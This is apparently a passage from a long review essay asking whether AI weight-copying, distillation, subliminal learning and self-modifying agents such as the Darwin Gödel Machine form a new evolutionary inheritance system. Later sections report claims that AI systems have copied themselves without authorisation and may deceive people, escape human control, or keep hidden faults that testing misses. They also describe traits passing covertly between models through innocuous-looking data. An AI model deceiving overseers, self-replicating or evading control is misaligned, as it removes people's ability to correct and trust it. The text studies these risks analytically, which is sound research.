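Growth rose near several of these dates, which seems a better record than writing's, but Nolan and Lenski chose the changes for their effect on how societies support themselves, so the list has some connection with population built in, whether or not fusion mattered. The plough is a clear counterexample. Turney credits it with a large economic surplus and more complex societies, yet world population grew no faster over the next thousand years. Information technology is another. World computing capacity per person grew by 58% a year between 1986 and 2007, but world product did not accelerate.

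Turney emphasises that each change made societies larger. This is a weaker claim than saying that each made them grow faster, since a society growing at a constant rate also becomes larger. He also does not try to explain why only some of the changes raised the growth rate.

### From genes to culture held by groups

Waring and Wood (2021) argue in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* that culture is gradually replacing genes as the main human inheritance system. They infer that the cultural group is also replacing the individual as the main unit of selection, because groups hold much of human culture.

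Waring and Wood start by noting that human genes take two or three decades to pass from one generation to the next, while people can pass on something they have learned within seconds. People can therefore solve a problem through culture before their genes adapt, which weakens natural selection on genes. Caesarean sections, for example, save mothers and babies who would otherwise have died, and have slightly increased the chance that a daughter born this way will need the operation herself. Such solutions depend on organised groups, since nobody could develop modern surgery alone. Waring and Wood accept that genes once limited culture, and think this may be why stone tools changed so little for nearly two million years. They believe the limits have since loosened and the shift to culture is accelerating.

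The biologist Stephen Stearns suggested in 2007 that humans had stalled partway through a transition, since migration keeps groups genetically similar and so weakens selection between them. Waring and Wood reply that groups don't need to differ genetically if they compete through their cultures. For example, a nation can keep its laws and language while its members marry foreigners. They add that a transition can still happen when people belong to several overlapping groups, as long as the groups affect survival and reproduction.

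This answers the point about genes, but the new unit of selection is still hard to identify. A cell normally shares the fate of a single body, but a person may belong to a nation, a company and a church, each of which can grow, split or collapse while the others continue. Waring and Wood suggest that stronger competition could make group boundaries firmer, which implies that clearly separate units do not yet exist.

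Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, propose two measures of the shift:

T_P = C / (C + G)

T_ω = V_group / V_total

The measure of inheritance, T_P, uses C, the share of the differences between people that culture explains, and G, the share that genes explain. If culture explains 30% of the differences in a trait and genes 20%, T_P is 0.6. The measure of individuality, T_ω, uses V_total, all the variation in people's reproductive success, and V_group, the part of that variation due to their groups.

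These measures make the theory easier to test, but T_P can miss culture's most successful products. If every child receives a vaccine, vaccination explains none of the differences in who falls ill, even if it prevents most of the illness. T_P could therefore fall as people depend more on culture. Neither measure includes economic output.

Waring and Wood also use the breeder's equation, which gives the change in an inherited trait per unit of time as

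ΔZ = h²S / G

Here G is the length of a generation, not the genetic share in T_P. S is the difference between the population average and the average among individuals who are copied or have children, and h² is the share of this difference that their successors inherit. Suppose potters make walls 10 millimetres thick on average, but apprentices choose masters whose walls average 8. If h² is 0.5, the average falls by 1 millimetre per cycle. It falls 25 times as fast if a cycle takes one year instead of 25. But S shrinks as thin walls become common, so the change eventually stops unless somebody finds a further improvement. The equation describes how quickly a trait spreads, but a growth mode also needs a supply of new improvements that lasts for many doublings.

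Farming provides their best economic evidence. Early farmers had worse health and nutrition than before, yet organised and well-armed farming states spread over most of the world. Selection among groups could explain this, since a group can outcompete others even if its members are worse off. But it explains the spread of farming better than its growth rate, because the world's population need not grow when one society merely takes another's land.

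### Transitions that did not speed anything up

Neither theme in the biological theory contains a measure of growth, so a biologist can identify a major transition without knowing whether anything grew faster. In *Mass Extinctions as Major Transitions*, Currie writes that research on the transitions is "theory-led," whereas research on fossils usually starts from a phenomenon that needs explaining. Hanson also starts from a phenomenon, a series of growth rates, so he can identify a growth mode without knowing what was reorganised or inherited.

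Robin and colleagues keep Szathmáry's transitions, with some changes, but use a separate term, major system transition, for a large and apparently irreversible change to whole ecosystems. The two can be far apart. Eukaryotic cells, whose origin is on every version of the list of major transitions, appeared perhaps 1.6 to 1.8 billion years ago, but they remained a minor part of ecosystems dominated by bacteria for about another billion years. They transformed the oceans only after some had evolved sex and complex bodies, and after oxygen had risen enough to support an energetic way of life. Robin and colleagues call the eukaryotic cell a facilitating transition, meaning that it was necessary for the later transformation but not sufficient.

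Insect colonies, too, had a delayed effect. Fossil ants date back about 100 million years, but ants became ecologically important only in the Eocene, which began about 56 million years ago. Ants and termites now make up around 2% of known insect species and more than half of insect biomass. Even so, Robin and colleagues doubt that social insects transformed ecosystems, because Hawaii had no native ones and its ecosystems do not seem fundamentally different from those on the mainland. They also deny that such colonies are a major transition, comparing the workers to an organ that cares for the queen's offspring. Photosynthesis, by contrast, supplied the oxygen that animals breathe, but it is not on the lists because it created neither a new individual nor a new form of inheritance.

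These judgements depend partly on thought experiments about what the world would look like without a given group, so nobody can check them the way they would check a growth rate. The human example is especially debatable. Robin and colleagues attribute humanity's transformation of the planet chiefly to written information, but they date the transformation to the last 10,000 years, and farmers had been changing landscapes for thousands of years before writing existed. The billion-year delay for eukaryotes is less open to doubt because it does not depend on any explanation of the later transformation.

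New collectives can even slow growth. In Rainey's pond, cells that use resources to make glue divide more slowly, but they may leave more descendants in the long run because their mats last longer. Large organisms also reproduce far more slowly than single cells. Some bacteria can divide every 20 minutes in good lab conditions, whereas a human generation takes about 25 years, or about 650,000 times as long. Each of Hanson's growth modes, by contrast, has a much shorter doubling time than the one before.

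Natural selection has no general tendency to favour transitions that raise growth rates. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* notes that fairly mundane advantages, such as greater efficiency or stability, can be enough to drive a transition. The new forms also do not have to replace the old ones. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* explains that simpler and more complex organisms continue to coexist. Bacteria still thrive among animals and plants. In an economy, by contrast, a sector that keeps growing faster than the rest eventually produces most of the output.

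The four uncontroversial transitions in individuality give a rough idea of how well a biological transition predicts a larger effect. According to Robin and colleagues, complex multicellular life transformed ecosystems, the eukaryotic cell did so only after a billion years and with help, and insect colonies arguably never did. The first cells created an ecosystem where none had existed, so there is no earlier rate of change to compare with theirs. Four cases are too few to estimate a probability, and ecological change is not economic growth. A new collective or inheritance system gives reason to expect that new things have become possible. To predict faster growth, one would also have to show how quickly the new system can expand its own means of production, and whether it still lacks something as important as oxygen was to the first animals.

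## How AI systems pass information to their successors

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Developers often reuse an earlier model's weights in a new model or train the new model on the earlier one's outputs. An AI system can also read files that its predecessors wrote.

| Route | What the successor receives | How exact the copy is | What people do |
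|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Every weight | Exact, unless someone compresses the file | Start the copy, or let software start it |
| Fine-tuning | Every weight, which further training then changes | Varies, since new training can overwrite old skills | Choose the parent model and the new examples |
| Merging | A mixture of several models' weights | No parent survives unchanged | Choose the parents and how to mix them |
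| Distillation | A teacher model's outputs | Approximate | Choose the teacher, the student and the prompts |
| Training on model-written text | Text, often mixed with human writing | Approximate, with losses that can build up | Collect the text, sometimes without knowing that a model wrote it |
| Stored notes and code | Files that an earlier system wrote | Exact, though a different model may use them differently | Set up the storage and decide what later systems can read |

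### Copying and changing weights

Developers store a model's weights in ordinary computer files, so they can copy them exactly. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each takes 14 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can carry in about two minutes. Software can detect a change of even one bit by comparing checksums, which are short numbers computed from each file. People also make inexact copies on purpose through quantization, which rounds each weight to fewer bits so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes 3.5 gigabytes.

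Fine-tuning continues a model's training, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula for a table of weights W₀:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

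B is a tall, narrow table of numbers, and A is a short, wide one. The rank, r, is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. α controls the size of the addition. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the parent model unchanged.

Training a neural network on a new task can erase what it learned before, because training adjusts its weights to the new task and does not reward it for keeping earlier skills. Erden (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, considers this a basic flaw of neural networks and argues that the usual remedy, mixing in old examples, becomes impractical as a system learns more. But how much a model forgets depends on how it is trained. Biderman and colleagues (2024) found that models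 trained with LoRA often learned a new task less well than fully fine-tuned ones but forgot less.

The simplest way to merge models is to average their corresponding weights. The models need the same internal layout, and merging usually works best if they descend from the same base model. Merging combines the work of several developers, somewhat as sex combines genes from two parents. But averaging two models always gives the same result, so it lacks the variation among children of the same parents that made recombination so effective in MacKay's model.

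### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models for others to download and adapt. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models from the site. Developers can tag a model with the name of the model they started from. The researchers used these tags to link each child to its parent, and noted whether the child was a fine-tuned model, a quantized copy, an adapter or a merge.

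The family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models in five generations. IBM's original model has eighteen children, five fine-tuned and the rest quantized. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have children of their own. Some other lineages are nearly 40 generations deep. The ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Merges were much rarer than other ways of deriving a model.

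To measure resemblance, Laufer and colleagues compared the terms in two models' descriptive records, giving more weight to rare terms. Models in the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other, on average, more than either resembled the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. If each child changed 10% of its parent's traits at random, it would share 90% with the parent but only about 81% with a sibling. If both children changed the same traits in the same way, each would still share 90% with the parent, but they would share 100% with each other. Laufer and colleagues therefore concluded that the changes were frequent and tended in the same direction.

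They found such a direction in several traits:

- **Licences** changed in 15% of the 320,065 cases where they could compare parent and child. The changes mostly ran from restrictive or commercial licences to permissive ones, sometimes apparently against the parent's terms.
- **Languages** became fewer, and support shifted towards English.
- **Documentation** shrank, with the child's description about half as long as the parent's on average. About 30% of derived models had descriptions that contained the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".
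- **Tasks**, such as translating text or classifying images, changed in 23% of cases, and about 95% of these changes fitted a single order from one kind of task to the next.

These traits describe a model but don't make it work. A developer can change a licence without changing any weights, and two siblings may have similar records because the same software filled them in. Laufer and colleagues also note that they could trace only the relationships that developers recorded, and that changes to the website affected what developers reported. The study is good evidence that models form long lineages and that people's choices push these lineages in common directions, but it does not measure how much of a parent's ability its descendants keep.

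### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can differ from the teacher in size and internal layout, because it learns to reproduce the teacher's behaviour rather than copying its weights.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compares two versions of distillation. Suppose that after the words "The cat sat on the", the teacher model gives "mat" a probability of 70%, "sofa" 20% and "floor" 10%. In hard-label distillation, the teacher picks one word with these probabilities, and the student model learns to predict that word. In soft-label distillation, the student learns from all the probabilities. Anyone who can obtain a model's text can use hard labels, but soft labels require access to its probabilities.

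Tang and colleagues had the student write the text and the teacher supply its own probabilities for each next word. Training then reduces the difference between the two models, which they measure as

D = Σ p_S ln(p_S/p_T)

Here p_S is the student's probability for a word, p_T is the teacher's, and the sum runs over all words. If the student's probabilities for the three words in the example are 50%, 30% and 20%, D is about 0.09. D is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.

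Distillation passes on a teacher model's common behaviour more reliably than facts it rarely uses, so a student can match its teacher on common text without learning everything the teacher knows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small students often fail on rare knowledge and are prone to making things up.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire traits that don't appear in its training text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a student on them without showing it the instruction. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

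Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 10,000 number lists per dataset. They asked the model about favourite animals in 50 different ways, 100 times each. Before training, 8.9% of the answers contained "wolf". In one set-up, training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves raised the share to 50.4%. The transferred preference depended heavily on the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training, which tells the model that it is Qwen, a helpful assistant. When the researchers removed that instruction, the share fell to 12.9%.

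Nief and colleagues called the effect an artefact of LoRA because it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights and was strongest at intermediate ranks. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) disputed this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. When they tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each rank, the peak at intermediate ranks disappeared. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time and a student with a rank-1 adapter did so 87% of the time. Other ways of restricting how closely a student could fit its examples also strengthened the effect, as did adding more distinct examples. Tang and colleagues also found the effect with full fine-tuning in a small model, so LoRA makes transfer easier but isn't necessary.

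Cloud and colleagues found that the effect required the teacher and student to share a base model. A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose that both start with weights θ, and that the teacher's preference changes its weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on number lists then change by about JΔ, where J describes how sensitive these outputs are to each weight. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, its own weights change in proportion to JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. How far this step goes in the teacher's direction depends on

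Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

A square is never negative, so the step cannot move the student away from the teacher, even though the data concern only numbers. The argument fails for a student with different starting weights, because the same change Δ would have a different effect on that student. It also doesn't prove that the student will acquire a preference, since the student could move only slightly towards the teacher.

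To find out what the models need to share, Tang and colleagues used small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives the share of students that were more likely to choose the animal than any control was, and the median gain among those students alone.

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
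|---|---|---|
| The same base model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same family, different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different families | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore does not require a shared base, but without one it was usually slight, and the medians leave out students that failed to beat the controls. A few gains were large, including one of 61 points between two Pythia models with different starting weights and data order.

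Part of the signal can be simply how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that preserved only these frequencies. In Pythia, the random lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer, but in OLMo they produced only 5% to 36%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that the instruction given to the teacher shifts its internal activity in a certain direction, and that training shifts the student's activity in the same direction. Parts of this direction are specific to each model, which would explain why transfer is weaker between different models.

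Models can also pass on skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher model to count letters in words and then had it answer ordinary instructions. A student trained on these answers became better at counting letters, while a control student trained on answers from a model without the extra training stayed at the starting accuracy of 26.6%. But more complex traits can be harder to pass on. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method failed for the opinion "AI is superior to humans", and that even simple preferences transferred clearly in only one of four models.

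A model can pass on a bias by selecting training data, without writing any of it. Feng and colleagues also studied a method that uses existing pairs of answers, one of which is marked as better. A teacher model scores each pair by how much an instruction, such as one to love owls, increases its preference for the better answer. A student model that trains on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the bias. Since developers use models to filter training data and grade answers, a model could influence its successors in this way without anyone intending it.

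### What gets lost when models train on model-written text

Small copying losses can build up when each model trains on text from the one before. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made this problem, called model collapse, widely known. According to the summary in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), errors first accumulate and the models drift away from the original data, and later rare items disappear for good.

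Sampling alone can cause such losses. Suppose a model states a certain fact in one of every 100,000 sentences on average, and writes 100,000 sentences for its successor. The chance that none of them contains the fact is about 37%. If the successor then never produces the fact, later generations can't recover it from the successor's text. Sampling also reduces variation. If each generation fits a bell curve to 100 samples from the previous curve, the variance falls by 1% per generation on average, so only about 37% remains after 100 generations. Real models give some probability to sentences they have never seen and train on far more text, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict its speed.

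The early experiments mostly replaced the old data in each generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues instead kept the original data and added each new generation's output. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on simple children's stories. Later models got worse at predicting the original stories when the researchers replaced the data each time, but did as well as the first model or better when they kept everything. The result was weaker for models that generate pictures of faces, which still got slowly worse and stopped producing details such as glasses.

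The table shows the difference in a simple case, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data and then produces data, with fresh noise, for the next model. It gives the approximate error after n models, as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Training data for each new model | Error after n models | 10 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output | n | 10 | 100 |
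| Only the latest model's output, but n times as much of it | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The original data and all later output | At most 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | 1.55 | 1.63 |

With the original data in the mix, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value. Larger amounts of purely model-written data slow the loss but don't stop it. However, keeping all the data means the tenth model has to train on ten times as much as the first. The "original" stories in the language experiment were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tested whether a lineage can preserve a fixed starting text. It could not show what had already been lost between human writing and those stories.

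Later studies differ on how much human data is enough to prevent collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic (model-written) data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that adding a small, fixed share of real data may not prevent it, though a sufficient amount can. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), even keeping all data produces a worse final model than using real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

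Some of this disagreement comes from different meanings of "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether errors grow without limit, while the 0.1% result concerns whether a model keeps improving. A lineage could avoid getting steadily worse and still stop improving. That also matters for inheritance, because the lineage would then pass on what it received without adding anything new.

Training each model on the best of its predecessor's text may help more than training it on a random part. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) treated self-training as a version of the experiments in which Kirby's artificial agents learned a language from earlier agents. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages to train the next. The researchers measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without selection, this measure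 rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Discarding the 30% of passages that another model scored lowest on tests of content and consistency prevented the fall, but discarding 30% at random did not.

This result fits Kirby's finding that learning from a limited sample can favour regular structure, and adds that the structure lasts only if something checks whether the text still communicates. However, it comes from five runs per condition with two models from 2023. Guo and colleagues also started each generation from the same base model, so every new student had already been trained on human language. A lineage that passed on everything through text might lose more.

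### Agents that inherit code and notes

An AI agent is a model inside a program that lets it act, for example by running commands and editing files. The program contains instructions, tools and often a place to save notes. A later agent can read these files before it starts work and benefit from earlier experience, even if its weights stay the same. Software copies the files exactly, but a weaker model may not be able to follow a stronger model's notes.

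The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) lets agents rewrite this program and keeps the versions that work. Its name refers partly to Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a Gödel machine, which would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They began with a single agent that could run commands and edit files, powered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each of 80 rounds then had four steps:

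1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High-scoring agents have a better chance, as do those with few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes an improvement.
3. It writes the improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tests the child on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

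Each child agent started with its parent's code, so the changes were heritable. They included tools for viewing and replacing part of a file instead of the whole file, and a procedure for trying a task several times and using a model to choose the best attempt. The first agent solved 20.0% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and the best agent solved 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

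In one comparison run, the first agent made all the changes instead of the later, improved agents, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system kept no archive and always continued from the latest agent, and progress was also worse. Twice, the line that led to the best agent passed through a child that scored lower than its parent. A system that kept only improvements would have abandoned that line.

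SWE-bench Verified has since proved flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the tests for at least 59.4% of these problems rejected correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. These flaws make the 50.0% an unreliable measure of programming ability. They are a weaker explanation for the rise, because the first and last agents used the same model and faced the same kind of test.

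Selection also inflates scores, since the highest of many noisy results is partly due to luck. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to guide the search, but only 30.7% on the full set. The first agent scored about 14% on both, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the full set.

The inherited code also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. Improvements developed with one model could thus help another without any training, though the size of the gain depended on the model.

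People still controlled much of the process. Zhang and colleagues chose the tests and wrote the rules for selecting parents, which the agents could not change. The model's weights stayed fixed, and one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Later systems loosen some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates agents by how well their descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes other systems, including Hyperagents, that can also change how they modify themselves.

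## Whether machine intelligence is a new inheritance system

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry ended their list of transitions with language, but they did not regard the list as complete. According to a machine-written abstract, their book *The origins of life* (1999) suggests that electronic storage and transmission of information might be a further major transition, already under way. In an interview for Web of Stories, an online archive of filmed recollections, Maynard Smith said that language gave people a second inheritance system alongside their genes, and that he and Szathmáry had not dealt with "the transition we're now living through, which is the electronic revolution."

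Both remarks are about electronic information in general, and neither mentions machines that learn. A model's weights are electronic information too. AI could therefore be a new inheritance system, a later stage of one that began with computers, or only a better tool for using what people have written.

### Digital information as a replicator

*Information in the Biosphere* (Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp, 2016) argues that digital information is a replicator comparable to RNA, DNA and culture. Computers copy it with hardly any errors, some files spread far more widely than others, and programs can combine parts of different files. The paper also describes digital evolution as largely Lamarckian, meaning that copies inherit acquired improvements. For example, people had made over 750 million edits to Wikipedia by 2016, and most were deliberate, unlike mutations.

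Part of their case is the volume of digital data. They estimated that the world stored about 5 × 10²¹ bytes in 2014, about 500 times what it would take to record the genome of every living person. They calculated that if storage kept growing by 30% to 38% a year, it would match all the DNA in all the cells on Earth in about 110 years. That figure assumes 38% growth, and at 30% it would take about 135 years. Volume is also a poor measure of inheritance, because most of that DNA consists of the same sequences repeated in enormous numbers of cells, and many stored files are never copied.

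Gillings and colleagues make the more useful point that software can act on digital information directly, whereas a written text has no effect until somebody reads it. Their examples are programs that choose what people see online, set prices and assign work. These programs were already common in 2016, so if acting without a human reader is what makes the system new, the system began well before large language models.

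### Evolvable AI

Szathmáry returned to the question in April 2026 with Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, and Luc Steels, an AI researcher. They warn in *Evolvable AI* that AI systems may soon be able to evolve in the Darwinian sense, which could amount to a new major transition.

They distinguish between breeder and ecosystem scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which versions reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, versions compete in an open environment, and those that spread best become common whether or not anyone wants them. Most current work is breeding. Researchers have improved prompts, for example, by generating variants and keeping the best ones. The classic digital ecosystem is Tierra, which Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago. There, small self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. Parasites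 evolved that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying by exploiting their neighbours. Hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites, although Ray had not programmed any of these strategies.

The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a summary of the paper, lists the forms of heredity that Müller and colleagues see in AI. A system can record what it has learned in a form that later versions inherit. Developers can also pass on adapters, merge models or start from existing weights. A system that can search public code does not have to rely on chance mutations. Müller and colleagues compare this to bacteria that take up resistance genes from another lineage.

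They also doubt that breeders would keep control of AI. Farmers could breed cows for milk without making them any better at escaping. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that developers instead select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and avoid control.

Müller and colleagues see signs of a transition in AI's growing complexity, its new forms of heredity, and teams of agents that work as a unit. But they name two thresholds that AI has not crossed, since people still maintain the systems and restrictions on deployment still prevent open-ended evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), a commentary on the paper, objects that similar trends occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution and are not yet evidence of a major transition. The objection is convincing for complexity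 and teamwork, which come in degrees, but less so for heredity, because a new store of information with its own copying process would matter even if it had so far produced little.

### A partnership or a technology like print

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, regards the partnership between people and machines as the transition. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, he takes three features of major transitions from Maynard Smith and Szathmáry: formerly independent units replicate only as a whole, they divide the work, and new ways to store and transmit information arise. He thinks AI differs from earlier computing because, before the 2020s, people did all the complex thinking, while computers stored information and ran fixed programs.

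To show how much people already depend on machines, he considers a nuclear explosion high above the United States that destroys most electronic equipment. In 1924, when only half of American households had electricity, the damage would not have been catastrophic. Today water, transport and food supplies would fail, and mass death would follow. This is strong evidence that people depend on electronics to survive. But very little of that dependence is on AI, and people can still have children without machines, so the partnership lacks the first of his three features.

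In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare AI models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which help people use information that others have gathered. They argue that a language model reorganises what people have written and makes it easier to use. They reject the idea that AI models are a new kind of agent.

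Agüera y Arcas agrees about where a model's knowledge comes from, and calls trained models "compressed distillations" of humanity's collective intelligence. Whether models are a new inheritance system depends mainly on what happens to that knowledge afterwards. If every improvement has to return to people before it reaches the next model, models are a stage in the copying of human culture, as printing presses are. The comparison with presses no longer holds if improvements can also go straight from one model to another, because a press retains nothing of the books it prints and passes nothing on to the next press.

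AI could be a cultural technology and still count as a major transition. Shalizi's *Major Transitions Minor*, a review of the 1999 book, summarises the major transitions as changes in either the replicators or how their information is replicated. A technology that changed how culture replicates could fit that description without being an agent or an organism.

### Domesticated or feral

The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that AI systems evolve but thinks people have domesticated them. He and Simon Friederich argued in *The Selfish Machine* that the results of evolution depend on who controls reproduction. Companies, regulators and customers mostly want helpful and obedient models, so selfish ones should not spread. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI could become very dangerous if it went feral, meaning it reproduced without human supervision.

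In *Evolvable AI*, Müller and colleagues replied that nobody controls the copying of models with public weights. Hobbyists, businesses and criminals all choose which versions to use, and some prefer models that hold people's attention or evade filters. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answered that selection by many people is still breeding, just as thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central plan. A model that criminals select for hacking is harmful, but it still reflects human purposes. Boudry argued that the Darwin Gödel Machine does too, because people chose its tests.

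Boudry then published a shorter version in *PNAS*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge very complex systems only by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or authorisation, though they did not attribute this ability to evolution. Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that for thousands of years dog breeders also judged animals by what they could see, without knowing any genetics.

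But puppies differ from one another, so a rare fault usually affects only a few dogs. Every exact copy of a model has the same faults. If a fault appears once in a million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it. If the copies then handle ten million tasks a day, the fault will appear about ten times a day.

Boudry's two essays also conflict over selection. In the later one, he writes that a deployed model's propagation does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. In the earlier one, he argues that when AI companies see apparent deception, they retrain their models and select against it. If they do, a deceptive tendency is more likely to survive when nobody detects it. This supports Müller and colleagues' warning that imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

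Testing makes the remaining faults harder to find, but it still reduces their number unless a fault also helps a model score well. Suppose each round of testing removes 90% of the versions with an obvious fault, 50% of those with a hidden fault, and none of the sound ones. After three rounds, the ratio of hidden to obvious faults has risen 125-fold, but the ratio of hidden faults to sound versions has fallen to an eighth of its starting value.

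Most of this exchange is about danger, and the two sides hardly disagree about heredity. Boudry grants that breeding and blind evolution both meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but argues that it matters who does the selecting.

### Persistence without descent

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, takes a position between these two. He calls a transition autogenic if a lineage produces something new from within itself and then comes to reproduce together with it. A lineage can also give rise to a separate one, as happened when a transmissible cancer that began in one dog's cells came to spread between dogs as its own lineage. People likewise produced AI, and Rainey thinks we could overlook a transition because we are used to treating AI as a tool. He describes three routes by which people and AI might form a new individual.

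| Route | What happens | Does the combination of people and AI reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | A lasting system improves through retraining and affects which people do well | No |
| Replicating AI | AI systems form their own lineages and enter partnerships with people | Possibly, if the partners' reproduction becomes linked |
| Inherited AI | Children receive AI systems derived from the ones their parents used | Yes, if a stable rule ensures that this happens in every generation |

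Rainey thinks current language models broadly fit the description of persistent AI. They show "persistence without descent", because retraining improves a system that continues to exist but has no offspring.

This description fits a chatbot that one company keeps updating, but it is less accurate for models with public weights. On Hugging Face, such models form long lineages, and a change in a parent's weights can reappear in its descendants. Zachar and Szathmáry's definition of copying requires only that. Rainey's standard is higher, because the replicating AI he describes would have its own cycles of descent. He acknowledges that the mixture of evolution and design makes it unclear what should count as reproduction in AI.

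### The five tests

AI systems pass on information in several ways, which do not all do equally well on the five tests for an inheritance system.

| | Copied or fine-tuned weights | Training on another model's outputs | Agents' notes and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate store | Yes | Yes, the outputs and then the student's weights | Yes, though it is a form of writing |
| Copying route of its own | Yes | Yes, no person has to read the outputs | Yes, software copies the files and a model reads them |
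| Unlimited heredity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enough fidelity | Yes for exact copies, uncertain over many rounds of fine-tuning | Partly, since rare knowledge often disappears | Yes, over 80 rounds in one experiment |
| Selection on content | Yes, mostly by people | Yes, mostly by people | Yes, through tests that people set |

Language models learn mostly from human writing, but their weights are a separate store that contains information the texts alone do not determine. The weights can change while the texts stay the same, for instance when a developer fine-tunes a model. Models trained on the same texts can also differ internally. Tang and colleagues found that traits passed only weakly between models with different starting weights, even within one model family.

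**Copying route.** A change in a model's weights appears in every copy of the file without passing through anyone's mind. The experiments on subliminal learning showed that a change can also reach a model that never receives the file, through data in which no human reader would have found it. A person copying a text by hand has to look at the letters, so AI passes this test more clearly than writing does.

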